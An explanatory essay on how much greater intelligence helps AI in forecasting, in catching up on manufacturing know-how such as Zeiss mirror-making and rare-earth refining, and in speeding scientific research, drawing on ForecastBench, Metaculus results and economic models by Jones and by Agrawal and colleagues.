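The psychologist Philip Tetlock gave the name "superforecasters" to people who consistently predict political and economic events unusually well. The Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is Tetlock, compares them with AI on a benchmark called ForecastBench. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, gives the scores on its index of accuracy and explains how to read them. Someone who gives a 68.9% chance to events that all happen, and 31.1% to events that all don't, scores 68.9. That makes it possible to convert the index into an equivalent Brier score:

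| Forecaster | Index | Equivalent Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Always says 50% | 50 | 0.250 |
| Ordinary language models | over 61 | about 0.15 |
| Ordinary people | 62.8 | 0.138 |
| Best specialized AI | 68.8 | 0.097 |
| Superforecasters | 68.9 | 0.097 |
| Always certain and always right | 100 | 0 |

On the benchmark, superforecasters and the best AI both have about 60% less error than someone who gives every event a 50% chance. We can't tell from its results how much of the remaining error is irreducible.

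AI caught up with superforecasters slightly sooner than the Forecasting Research Institute expected. The Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025) projected that AI would match them in late 2026, with a wide margin of error. Its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. AI may have an edge on some of the benchmark's questions, such as where a share price or an economic statistic will be on a certain date, because it can look up a lot of data. The other questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and many require judgment about one-off events. Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on these too.

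The weak point of this comparison is that the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024 and the AI systems answered different questions later. The Institute adjusts for the questions' difficulty but acknowledges that the adjustment gets less reliable with time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although experiments show that teams do better. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it isn't neutral, but the lack of teamwork matters here because Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was about teams in particular.

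A tournament on the forecasting website Metaculus avoids most of these problems, because people and AI systems answer the same questions at the same time. In spring 2026, ten professional forecasters and 173 bots predicted things like how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file to go public by mid-March. Metaculus picked the ten bots that did best on other questions, combined each team's forecasts, and compared the two teams on 99 questions. The bots couldn't see the professionals' forecasts.

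In spring, the bot team scored −1.25 (95% confidence interval −4.87 to 2.37), where zero is a tie and a negative score means the professionals did better. The professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but when the bots won, they often won by more. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots had clearly lost, with a score of −20.03. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the bots scored −0.26 in summer 2026, a difference from zero that could easily be chance (p = 0.935). Nine of the ten professionals had individually beaten every bot in spring, but only four did in summer.

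Bots have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, an open competition. On August 20, 2026, they held five of the top ten places, including first, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). De Neufville works with Preseen, which makes one of the competing bots. But luck plays a big part in these rankings. Preseen's bot came third in the spring cup and was 40th early in the summer cup.

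### Independent forecasts or copied prices?

An AI system could match good human forecasters by copying them. ForecastBench shows participants the current market price on its market questions, and Good Judgment points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. The Financial Times tested an AI system on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions and found that it did about as well as the market, partly because it relied heavily on market prices. Before the September 2025 decision, superforecasters were 100% sure of a rate cut, while the AI was at times below 90%. The Fed did cut rates, but on a single event the superforecasters' greater confidence improves the Brier score by only about 0.01.

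Good market prices are hard for anyone to improve on. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) looked at the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by August 2026 and found that, after allowing for luck across so many tests, none clearly beat the prices they had seen. The superforecasters' median and Cassi's system came closest.

Evidence conflicts on whether AI forecasts add information beyond the market price. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026) examined 25 rounds of ForecastBench and found that general-purpose models added almost none, and that larger models did no better. Superforecasters added roughly ten times as much in the one round for which their forecasts are public. The hedge fund Bridgewater had more success with a specialized system. According to *AI Forecasting is Quietly Reaching Human Expert Level*, the system did worse than the price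 in busy markets, but combining its forecast with the price beat the price alone. The best systems therefore probably add a little information.

### How the prediction stands

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has held so far. The best AI is about as good as trained people, and nobody has shown that it is meaningfully better. But AI was clearly worse than the best people until 2026, so the prediction had not been seriously tested before then. We would expect AI to be roughly tied with experts now whether there is a hard limit near human level or AI is on its way past them.

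Alexander expects the next two years to settle the matter. If AI keeps improving at the same rate, it will soon be well ahead, and the prediction will have failed. A plateau would be harder to interpret, because it could mean either that little reducible error is left or that AI relies on human forecasts and inherits their mistakes.

In *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*, Daniel Reeves says he thinks Alexander extrapolates too readily. Reeves helped write a 2010 study which found that prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% on American football games and 6% on film revenues. Such small margins would make sense if even crude methods capture most of the available information.

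In *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (2026), Alexander replies that sport is a bad guide because leagues try to make games unpredictable. They use salary caps and player drafts to keep teams evenly matched, since few people would watch if the result were obvious. On Metaculus, where most questions are about world events, the gap in Brier score between guessing and the best forecasters is 0.13, compared with 0.04 in the football data. This shows that world events are more predictable than football, but not how much more predictable they could become.

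Alexander thinks there is about a 70% chance that AI will forecast far better than the best people, and he estimates how much better by analogy. For events that the market gives a 50% chance and that do happen, AI would give an average chance of 54% if it improved on experts by as much as prediction markets improved on simple models, and 62% if it improved on them by as much as chess engines have improved on grandmasters. Forecasting may not resemble chess at all, so these figures are little more than guesses.

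However, the gain of four percentage points is bigger than it sounds. An AI could achieve it by recognizing that half of these events have a 64% chance and the other half a 36% chance. The average probability it gives to the events that happen would be only 54%, because some of them come from the less likely half. But someone deciding whether to prepare for one of these events would probably want to know which half it was in.

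Forecasts of AI progress suggest that experts still make avoidable errors. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a list of famous open questions in mathematics, by the end of the year, which it then did. One surprise proves little, but forecasters could correct for an error that goes in the same direction every year. Some experts doubt that the forecasts have been consistently too low.

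### What a small edge is worth

A small improvement in accuracy can be worth a lot of money. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if an event happens trades at 60 cents, but the event's true probability is 0.7. A buyer earns 10 cents per contract on average, a return of about 17%, even though correcting the price would improve the expected Brier score by only 0.01. A trader who can find hundreds of such contracts will make money quite reliably.

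One founder told Alexander that an AI system had turned $35 into $2 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months. The founder didn't expect to repeat this, because the system had used up most of the easy opportunities and others now had similar systems. Successful traders are also more likely to tell such stories than unsuccessful ones.

Trading profits are a poor measure of economic impact because one trader's gain on a prediction market is another's loss. Total output rises only if someone makes a better decision because of the forecast. Suppose a company can spend $650,000 on a project that will bring in $1 million if a new law passes. If it thinks the law has a 60% chance, it will turn the project down. If it knows the chance is 70%, it will go ahead and gain $50,000 on average. But if the project costs $500,000, the company will go ahead in either case, and the better forecast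 is worth nothing. Small improvements in accuracy often don't change a decision.

Decision-makers also need to know what will happen if they choose one option over another, and AI may be weaker at predicting this. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute had tested AI about a year earlier on conditional questions, such as how one party's victory would change the chance of a stock market crash. In that test, AI did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander consulted thought it was still worse than top superforecasters.

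AI forecasts can be useful without being more accurate than people's, because they are much cheaper. Alexander commissioned a forecast from the company FutureSearch on whether Americans will catch half as many colds by 2040. It took five minutes and cost $8, while a team of superforecasters would have taken weeks and charged thousands of dollars. Companies could buy $8 forecasts for decisions they now make by guesswork. This gain comes from running more copies of a forecaster.

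### New data and "cloud laws"

Irreducible error also depends on what data the forecaster has. Suppose a new poll would show that the candidate with a 0.7 chance of winning has a chance of either 0.9 or 0.5, with equal likelihood. Someone who uses the poll perfectly has an expected Brier score of 0.17, the average of 0.09 and 0.25. The poll lowers the error by 0.04. Without it, perfect reasoning would change a forecast of 0.6 to 0.7, which lowers the error by only a quarter as much.

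AI can already gather public facts that human forecasters would skip. For one question in the Metaculus Cup, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic documents from Ethiopia's election board. For another, it monitored Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel plans. De Neufville estimates that a language model can do a week of a forecaster's research in half an hour.

AI could also help people collect new data by designing surveys or analyzing readings from thousands of sensors. This partly answers Sosin's argument that a reasoner needs contact with reality to learn new facts. But the available data would still limit forecasting, because surveys and sensors cost money and experiments take time.

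Noah Smith suggests another way past the limit: AI might use regularities that are too complex for a person to grasp or explain. He calls these "cloud laws" and gives language as an example. Researchers spent decades looking for simple rules that would let a computer converse, without much success, and then language models learned to do it from examples. If economies or political systems follow similar laws, the human experts who seem close to the limit may only be close to what a human mind can find. Smith thinks AI would make such discoveries mainly because it can handle huge amounts of data at once, and less because it is cleverer than a person.

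Weather forecasting gives this idea some support, since GraphCast predicts the atmosphere well even though nobody programmed the equations of physics into it. But complex regularities generally take more data to learn than simple ones. Language models learned from trillions of words and weather models from decades of detailed records, but the United States has held only 60 presidential elections, most of them before modern polling. An AI might get around this by learning from individual voters, but voters in the same election tend to respond to the same events, so a million of them provide far less information than a million elections would.

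## Manufacturing know-how: where unrecorded knowledge limits the value of intelligence

A manufacturer trying to catch up with a rival lacks know-how that the rival's employees use but have never written down and often can't put into words. Economists call this tacit knowledge. If production depends heavily on it, an AI could be far more intelligent than any engineer and still be unable to run a competitive factory.

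### Mirrors for chipmaking machines

Noah Smith's main example on Noahpinion is Zeiss, the German company that makes mirrors for ASML. ASML is the only company that sells extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the circuits on the most advanced chips. Smith writes that if one of these mirrors were the size of Germany, its biggest bump would be a millimeter high, though Zeiss's own figure is just under a tenth of a millimeter.

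Smith argues that nobody, even at Zeiss, knows how Zeiss does this, because the method consists of countless small tricks and each employee knows different ones. If a blueprint or a few former employees could explain it, China would have stolen the blueprint or hired the employees.

China has tried something close to this. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) describes a secret laboratory in Shenzhen where former ASML engineers reverse-engineered the company's machines. China recruited chip experts with signing bonuses that started at $420,000 to $700,000. The team finished a prototype in early 2025, and by December it could generate EUV light but had not produced a working chip. People familiar with the project told Reuters that it would have been nearly impossible without the ASML veterans, and that it lagged largely because researchers had struggled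 to get optics like Zeiss's. So the engineers brought quite a lot of knowledge with them, but presumably not how to polish a Zeiss mirror, since they came from ASML. China has the same difficulty with older technology. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the leading Chinese machine of the previous generation uses lenses from Zeiss.

Even perfect mirrors wouldn't be enough to build an EUV machine. The machine has over 100,000 components from about 5,000 suppliers, according to Gilli, Gilli and colleagues (2026), in *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China*. Each has to work without its heat or vibration disturbing the others. ASML and its suppliers learned to do this through decades of failures and repairs, and no single person knows all of it. Keeping a machine running also takes know-how. One ASML engineer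 predicted a failure by feeling a barely perceptible warp in a cooling hose.

Estimates of how long China will need vary widely. People close to the Shenzhen project told Reuters that 2030 was a realistic target for working chips. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) quotes experts who doubt that China can develop a viable machine within ten years. In *자이스 "中 EUV, ASML 따라잡는 데 15년…수출규제는 역효과"* (Kwon, 2026), the head of Zeiss's chip division called 15 years reasonable. However, he also opposes tighter export controls, and a long estimate makes them look less necessary.

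Smith somewhat overstates how mysterious the process is. Zeiss has applied for more than 1,500 patents related to EUV, so part of the knowledge is in writing. Machines have also taken over some of the skilled work. *Extreme UV lithography preserves Moore's law* (Van den Berg, 2005) quotes a Zeiss manager who said the company had once relied on people with "golden hands" to polish its optics, but that EUV mirrors required an automated system. Zeiss says many decisions still need its experts' experience. A rival would need time and equipment as well as know-how, since the newest mirrors take about a year to make and Zeiss and ASML had to invent the equipment to measure them.

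### Refining rare earths

Rare earths are metals that manufacturers use in strong magnets, for example in electric cars and missiles. China mines about 60% of the world's magnet rare earths but does more than 90% of the refining, according to the IEA's *New projects, partnerships and policies are needed to address supply chain risks*. The gap suggests that ore isn't the main bottleneck.

The hard part is separating the metals from each other, because they behave almost identically in chemical reactions. Most refiners use solvent extraction. They mix a solution of the metals with a second liquid that absorbs one metal slightly more readily than its neighbor in the periodic table, let the liquids settle into layers, and repeat. A plant may need hundreds of these stages (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2014, *A critical review on solvent extraction of rare earths from aqueous solutions*).

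Small tricks can matter a great deal in such a process. Suppose a plant starts with equal amounts of two metals and wants a thousand times as much of one as of the other. If each stage improves the ratio by 5%, the plant needs 142 stages. If better control of acidity and flow raises that to 10%, it needs only 73. A real plant is more complicated, but a refiner that has spent decades finding such improvements will have much lower costs than a newcomer with the same textbook.

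However, know-how is only part of the reason for China's lead. New Security Beat notes that the technology came from the United States, where environmental and regulatory concerns held back the industry. The know-how can also be transferred. *China strikes at West's softest rare earths spot* reports that Beijing is clamping down on exports of refining technology and talent, which makes sense only if experienced engineers can teach others.

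Other countries are slowly rebuilding the skills. Idaho National Laboratory, a US government lab, helped MP Materials with an expansion that included a few hundred separation units. Experienced staff taught junior ones as they fixed problems together. Saskatchewan Research Council's *Innovation by Design* (2023, updated 2026) describes a Canadian plant that uses separation technology designed in-house and should be fully running in 2027. BOFIT's *China retains dominance of critical raw material production* (2026) finds that refining outside China is growing, but from a small base.

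### Why an outsider can't deduce it

*Transformative AI and Firms*, by Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs, quotes the philosopher Michael Polanyi's summary of tacit knowledge, "we know more than we can tell", and retells a story from the management scholar Ikujiro Nonaka. In 1985, engineers at the Japanese company Matsushita were designing a home bread machine, but the dough kept baking unevenly. They X-rayed dough kneaded by the machine and dough kneaded by a professional baker, and learned nothing useful. A software developer, Ikuko Tanaka, then spent months as an apprentice to the head baker of an Osaka hotel and noticed that he stretched and twisted the dough in a distinctive way. After another year of trials, the machine could do the same. The engineers were presumably intelligent enough to understand the technique, since they later built a machine around it, but they had no way to learn about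 it from the office.

In his 1945 essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economist Friedrich Hayek described a different kind of unrecorded knowledge, which he called knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". One of his examples was a shipper who earns a living by knowing which cargo ships are about to sail half empty. The shipper could easily put this into words, but such facts are spread among thousands of people and soon go out of date, so nobody can collect them all in one place. Hayek therefore argued that a central planner, however capable, couldn't match a market in which each person acts on what they know. The argument applies equally to a highly intelligent AI that hasn't been given these facts.

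Intelligence reduces how much an outsider has to find out by trial and error. Suppose a mirror depends on 20 settings with two plausible values each, which gives about a million combinations. An outsider who can work out ten of the settings from physics still has 1,024 combinations left. If the remaining settings don't affect each other, the outsider can find the best values in 11 trials by changing one setting at a time, which takes less than three years at three months per trial. If the best value of each setting depends on all the others, the outsider may have to try every combination, which would take 256 years.

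A more intelligent outsider who could settle 15 of the settings in advance would need at most 32 trials, or eight years. That is an enormous improvement, but the outsider still couldn't deduce every setting from first principles. Gilli and colleagues' account of how the parts of an EUV machine disturb each other suggests that chipmaking is closer to the harder case.

An outsider can also avoid the problem by inventing a different process. Gilli and colleagues consider this China's most rational bet, and point to research on producing EUV light with particle accelerators instead of lasers fired at tin. Chemistry World describes new ways to separate rare earths, such as membranes that let only certain metals through. These approaches would make some of the incumbents' experience obsolete, and a smarter AI might well be good at finding them. But each needs a lot more development, during which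 its inventors would have to build up their own know-how.

### What an AI doesn't know about the office

Offices also depend on unrecorded knowledge. Suppose a firm asks an AI system to draft a contract renewal for a large customer. The system can read the old contract, but it has no record of a promise a sales manager made over lunch, or of the customer's lawyer always rejecting one clause. Any employee on the account could supply these facts in a minute. The AI can't work them out by reasoning, and it may not detect that it needs to ask. Chatterji and colleagues therefore expect employees who can add such context to become especially valuable as AI takes on more tasks.

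In Mertens and colleagues' tests, the best models still failed almost 30% of the time on prompts that contained all the necessary information. Missing context can't explain those failures, so weak reasoning may be the cause.

Unrecorded knowledge probably explains some failures in real projects. In METR's first trial, in early 2025, 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer on average when they could use AI on software projects they knew well. METR listed the programmers' undocumented knowledge of the code as one likely reason, along with the AI's unreliability. He et al. tentatively found that AI helped more in new projects than in older ones, which fits this explanation because older projects have more history to know about.

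But better tools can reduce the problem of missing context. In METR's second trial, a few months later, AI seemed to speed up returning programmers instead of slowing them down, although the estimate was very uncertain. Their projects' unwritten rules had presumably changed little, so better tools had probably overcome part of the difficulty. Newer coding agents can search a whole project for clues about how its authors like things done, so they need less explanation.

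As AI models improve, a firm gains more from writing down what it knows, because the effects of context and ability multiply. Suppose an AI has the context it needs for 70% of a firm's tasks and completes 70% of those correctly, so 49% of all its work is usable. A smarter model that gets 95% right raises this to about 67%, and a perfect one raises it to 70%. If the firm also supplied the missing context, 95% of the smarter model's work would be usable.

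### Genius on demand

*Genius on Demand* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) formally models the value of extra intelligence to an organization that already has some knowledge. The questions the organization faces are points on a line from 0 to 1, and it knows the answer only to the question at the midpoint. The further a question is from the midpoint, the less that answer helps with it.

Routine workers apply existing knowledge, so they answer a question by guessing from the known answer. At distance d, the guess is worth

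V = 1 − d/q

where q measures how much error the decision can tolerate. Beyond a distance of q, a guess would do more harm than good, so routine workers leave the question alone.

Geniuses create new knowledge. They can find the exact answer to any question, but the effort rises with the square of the distance, so their answer is worth

V = 1 − ηd²

where η measures how costly new knowledge is for them. A smarter genius has a lower η.

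When geniuses are scarce, a manager should give them the questions on which they most outperform routine workers. Unless η is large, those are the questions at the point where routine workers have to give up. Geniuses add little on questions close to a known answer, because a routine worker's guess is almost as good, and their own costs are high on questions very far from one.

When q is 0.25 and η is 2, a genius adds 0.195 to a question at distance 0.05, 0.875 at the edge of what routine workers can do, and 0.5 at either end of the line. Each new genius gets the best question still available, so the value of adding one depends on how the questions rank. The figures in the table are calculated here from the model's formulas.

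| Share of questions that geniuses already handle | Value of using a genius on the next question |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.88 |
| 25% | 0.77 |
| 50% | 0.64 |
| 75% | 0.47 |
| 90% | 0.20 |
| 100% | 0 |

The first geniuses add the most value. The value of each additional genius falls quite slowly until geniuses handle about three quarters of the questions, then falls quickly. The average value of a question rises from 0.25 when routine workers handle every question to 0.83 when geniuses do, and at that point another genius adds nothing.

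Agrawal and colleagues then add an unlimited supply of AI geniuses, which may be somewhat less efficient than human ones. At first the organization keeps its routine workers where they are. AI answers questions that nobody could get to before, and human geniuses move to the questions furthest from what is known, where their advantage over AI is greatest. Later the organization reassigns everyone, and AI replaces the routine workers completely if its η is no higher than 1/q², which is 16 in the example. If the AI's η is 3, a human genius adds at most 0.25 to a question, compared with 0.88 for the first genius before AI.

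Making the AI smarter also has diminishing returns in this model. With AI on every question, cutting its η from 4 to 2 raises the average value from 0.67 to 0.83, and cutting it again to 1 raises it to 0.92. The limit of 1 comes partly from the assumption that the organization has a fixed set of questions. In practice, a firm with unlimited geniuses would probably start asking questions it had never thought worth pursuing. In the model, the geniuses' discoveries also disappear after use, whereas a real firm could keep them and build on them.

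The model assumes that everyone starts from the same known answer, so accounting for tacit knowledge makes it less favorable to geniuses. A question about polishing may be much closer to what a Zeiss technician knows than to anything in print. With the numbers above, a technician at a distance of 0.05 produces a value of 0.8, while an outside genius at a distance of 0.5 produces 0.5.

In the model, a genius can also find any answer by thinking hard enough. Agrawal and colleagues illustrate this with the mathematician John von Neumann, who solved a puzzle about a fly going back and forth between two bicycles by summing an infinite series in his head. The puzzle includes every number needed to solve it. But to work out why a mirror polishes unevenly, even von Neumann would have had to gather information in the workshop.

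### Recording what workers know

Smith expects AI to get around much of this. He imagines American rare earth refiners giving their workers smart glasses and gloves that record everything they do, and putting sensors throughout the plant. An AI system would combine the data and suggest small changes. Many would fail, but the plant would quickly adopt the ones that worked and start another round.

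Machine learning makes this more plausible than it was 20 years ago. Earlier automation required somebody to state the rules, whereas a model can learn from examples that nobody can explain. Chatterji and colleagues call the result "machine-tacit knowledge". A baker has to train each apprentice separately, but a company can copy a trained model to all its plants.

The best evidence that AI can spread unrecorded know-how comes from customer support. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 support agents, some of whom received an AI assistant trained on the company's past conversations. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents gained the most, while the best agents became only slightly faster and the quality of their work fell a little. The economists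 think the assistant passed the best agents' habits on to the others.

The assistant used a version of GPT-3, which is far less capable than current models. Its advantage was having data on a huge number of the company's own conversations, including which ones had gone well. This supports Smith's view that such gains depend mainly on AI's ability to handle a lot of data quickly, and much less on its raw intelligence.

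Support conversations are unusually easy to learn from, though, because they are already text. A camera can record how a technician moves, but not how hard a polishing tool presses or what a warped hose feels like, so a factory would need many more sensors. Reuters reports that the Shenzhen project already has a camera filming each desk where about 100 recent graduates take apart and reassemble parts of lithography machines. People familiar with the project called this work key to China's efforts, but Reuters doesn't mention any AI that learns from the footage.

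Smith's plan also works better for a firm that already has the know-how than for one trying to catch up. American refiners can record only what their own workers do, and those workers don't know the Chinese tricks. The refiners would have to rediscover those tricks through trials. Higher intelligence would help most in this part of the plan, because AI could speed up the trials by choosing more promising changes and noticing small effects.

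Zeiss, by contrast, has plenty of knowledge to record but good reason to hesitate. That knowledge is hard to steal while it is spread among thousands of people, but if Zeiss put it into a single model, a hacker could copy it in an afternoon. Smith thinks faster copying would be mostly good for the economy, because lagging firms would catch up and prices would fall, but he acknowledges that it could weaken the incentive to develop new techniques.

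## Scientific research: what smarter AI adds when experiments take time

Unlike a factory catching up with its rivals, scientists are trying to find out things nobody knows yet, and they often have to wait for the answer. Growing a cell culture can take days or weeks, a study in animals takes months, and one in people can take years. If the speed of research depends mainly on how long experiments take, an AI system that thinks a thousand times faster than any scientist could still bring results forward only slightly.

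The effect of smarter AI on research matters a lot because most long-run growth comes from new knowledge. In *AI in Research & Development* (2026), a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, the economist Benjamin Jones noted that American income per person is about 18 to 20 times what it was in 1870, mainly because people have found better ways of doing things. He estimates that each dollar of research spending brings society at least five dollars in benefits.

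### The marginal returns to intelligence

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay from October 2024, Amodei imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". It consists of millions of copies of a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He rejects both the idea that it would solve every scientific problem within days and the idea that it would add very little. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from hiring another pilot, and in the same way the value of more intelligence depends on what else is scarce. Amodei therefore proposes to ask about the "marginal returns to intelligence" in each field, and lists five things that can limit them:

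- The outside world has its own speed. Cells don't grow faster for a clever experimenter, and many experiments can't start until earlier ones finish.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them.
- Some systems are so complex or chaotic that even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly better than people can.
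- People impose constraints, such as the legal requirements for clinical trials.
- Physical laws set absolute limits, for example on how much computation fits on a chip.

Amodei expects AI to find ways around many of these limits over time, though not around physical laws. It might learn from cells in a dish what scientists now learn from live animals, or help build a bigger particle accelerator sooner.

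He forecasts 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in 5 to 10 years. He thinks more than half of the field's progress comes from about one major discovery a year, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR, and that AI could make these discoveries at least ten times as often. He gives three reasons for thinking that talent limits how often they happen. First, the same few people often make several of them. Second, many could have come years earlier. For example, biologists had known about the bacterial system behind CRISPR since the 1980s but took another 25 years to see that it could edit genes. Third, successful projects often started as cheap afterthoughts.

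Each of these observations has another possible explanation. Scientists who make one big discovery get more money and better students, which makes a second discovery likelier even if they are no cleverer than their colleagues. Biologists in the 1980s knew many odd facts about bacteria, and somebody would have had to test a lot of them to learn that CRISPR, which looks obvious in hindsight, was the useful one. We also hear much less about the cheap afterthoughts that failed. And part of the tenfold gain comes from the number of researchers, because Amodei's claim is about having many more talented ones. Running more copies of a model would provide some of that gain without making the model any smarter.

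Jones offers what is probably a better argument for Amodei's optimism. As knowledge accumulates, each scientist can master a smaller share of it. Researchers who move away from their earlier work tend to write papers with less impact, and this penalty has grown since the 1970s. An AI system that has read the whole literature might make connections that no specialist would, even if it reasoned no better than the specialists.

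Amodei doubts that a century of progress could fit into a single year, because some experiments have to follow others. Greater intelligence can still shorten the sequence. Suppose a team needs a month to plan an experiment and three months to run it, and that one experiment in ten works. On average, the team succeeds after 40 months. An AI that plans instantly, but no better, cuts this to 30. If half of the AI's experiments work, the average falls to six months, and if all of them do, it falls to three, the time needed to run one experiment. Most of the gain comes from choosing better experiments rather than planning faster. More money could also speed up success. A team that could afford to run ten of its original experiments side by side would have a 65% chance of success in the first round.

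### People, machines and bottlenecks

Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, turned Amodei's question into a model. A research team wants to improve some outcome, such as survival from a certain cancer, and this takes many different tasks. As in the simple version on Windows on Theory, machines do some of them and people do the rest, but here the machines include microscopes and centrifuges as well as AI. If Z is the outcome and r(j) is the amount of task j that the team gets done, the speed of progress is

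Ż = ζZ^φ [∫₀¹ r(j)^θ dj]^(1/θ)

where ζ is a constant and φ determines whether progress gets easier or harder as it accumulates. The part in square brackets is a CES average, like the one in Kording and Marinescu's production function. The strength of the bottlenecks depends on θ, and σ = 1/(1 − θ). Jones's main case is θ = −1, so σ is 0.5 and the average is a harmonic mean.

The team divides a fixed budget between tasks to make as much progress as possible. When σ is 0.5, it should spend on each task in proportion to the square root of the task's unit cost. Progress per dollar is then 1 divided by the square of the sum of those roots. In American research, about two thirds of spending goes to labor, so we assume machines account for the other third and scale the sum to 1. If machines become 100 times as productive, their unit cost falls to a hundredth and its square root to a tenth. Their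 part of the sum drops from 1/3 to 1/30, which lowers the whole sum to 0.7 and makes progress 1/0.7² = 2.04 times as fast.

| Machine intelligence | Speed of progress | Elasticity at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 1.23 | 0.26 |
| 10 | 1.68 | 0.14 |
| 100 | 2.04 | 0.05 |
| Without limit | 2.25 | 0 |

The last column shows Jones's most general result, that the elasticity of progress with respect to machine intelligence equals machines' share of research spending. If a third of the budget goes to machines and they become 1% more productive, the team gains about as much as it would from a budget one third of a percent larger. The machines' share can't exceed the whole budget, so the elasticity can't exceed 1. The elasticity also falls as machines improve, because the team moves the money it saves to the tasks that people do.

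In this model, "intelligence" means how much a machine gets done at the tasks it already performs. Halving the price of machines has the same effect as doubling their productivity, so a laboratory would benefit equally from smarter AI and from an equivalent price cut.

The table overstates AI's effect in one respect, because it assumes that microscopes, buildings and chemicals improve along with the software. If AI does half of the machines' tasks and the other half stay as they are, even infinitely capable AI makes progress only 1.44 times as fast.

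The limits change greatly once AI takes over work from people. The first column of results below uses Jones's formula, in which all machines become infinitely productive. The second column, calculated here by combining his results, assumes that machines don't improve at half of the tasks they already do.

| Share of human research tasks that AI takes over | Limit if all machine tasks improve | Limit if half of them improve |
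|---|---|---|
| None | 2.25 | 1.44 |
| 25% | 4 | 2.25 |
| 50% | 9 | 4 |
| 90% | 225 | 18 |
| 100% | No limit | 36 |

Jones calls AI transformative if it makes progress ten times as fast, which is roughly the speedup Amodei expects in biology. In the first column, this requires AI to take over at least 53% of what researchers do, and in the second, about 78%. They disagree more about how much of a biologist's job AI can take over than about how bottlenecks work. Amodei explicitly describes a virtual biologist who does nearly everything, including designing the experiments and directing laboratory robots or human assistants. Jones thinks it more realistic to expect that in many fields AI will do most of the thinking but little of the experimental work.

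Taking over more tasks has a limited effect on progress if AI does them badly. Jones considers a case in which machines start with half the tasks and a third of the spending, then take over all the remaining tasks without getting any better relative to people. Progress becomes only 2.25 times as fast.

Much smaller gains would still matter greatly. American productivity has grown by about 1.8% a year in the long run, which compounds to a 15-fold rise over 150 years. At 2.6% a year, the rise would be nearly 50-fold.

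### How strong are the bottlenecks?

These limits are only as reliable as the value of σ, and Jones's evidence for it is indirect. He and Mohammad Ahmadpoor estimated the parameter separately in hundreds of scientific and technical fields and found bottlenecks in all of them, with a median θ of about −1. But as Jones acknowledges, they compared different combinations of people and didn't vary what machines could do. They found that a brilliant scientist can't fully make up for a weak colleague, but we can't infer from this how well a brilliant AI could make up for a shortage of laboratory mice.

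The maximum speedup depends heavily on σ. If machines account for a third of spending and become infinitely capable, progress is at most 1.8 times as fast when σ is 0.33, 3.4 times when it is 0.67, and 7.6 times when it is 0.8. σ might well be lower than 0.5 for tasks like clinical trials, which analysis cannot replace. It might be higher where a good simulation can stand in for an experiment.

Jones also appeals to history. A computer takes a minute to invert the matrix for a large regression, which would take an economist a lifetime by hand, yet our understanding of the economy hasn't improved nearly as much. Telescopes and microscopes are far better than the naked eye, but astronomers still struggle with dark matter and doctors with many diseases. This is decent evidence that one excellent tool doesn't transform a field. It is weaker evidence of exactly how strong the bottlenecks are,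 because the remaining problems may have become harder at the same time, and economics might have slowed down without computers.

The limit of 2.25 is also too high because it assumes that wages stay constant. Once machines cost almost nothing, this lets the team spend the money it saves on 50% more people. A single laboratory could do this, and Jones defends the assumption for research in general because research is only about 3% of the economy. But training a biologist takes years, so a whole field couldn't expand that quickly. If the number of researchers stays the same, the formula gives a limit of 1.5.

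Jones treats the quality of AI and the share of tasks it performs as separate quantities, which probably makes the returns to intelligence look too low. Suppose a scientist costs $100 an hour and an AI system costs $5. The laboratory should use the AI for any task it performs at least a twentieth as fast as the scientist. If the next model is twice as productive at everything, it also takes over the tasks that the old one performed between a fortieth and a twentieth as fast as the scientist. Jones mentions in a footnote that one could model the automation share this way, but keeps quality and share separate for simplicity.

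When machines get better at their existing tasks and also take over new ones, the elasticity can exceed 1. Doubling machine productivity makes progress 1.23 times as fast if machines keep the same tasks. If they start with half of the tasks and the same improvement lets them take over half of the rest, progress becomes 2.12 times as fast. The cap therefore applies to machines that get better at a fixed set of tasks. A rise in a benchmark score or in training compute may come with both kinds of improvement.

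Physical tasks also limit the effect. Making a model twice as smart doesn't enable it to use a pipette, so somebody will have to build it a robot or do the pipetting. If more than half of a field's human tasks are like this, then with σ at 0.5 even a country of geniuses can't make research ten times as fast.

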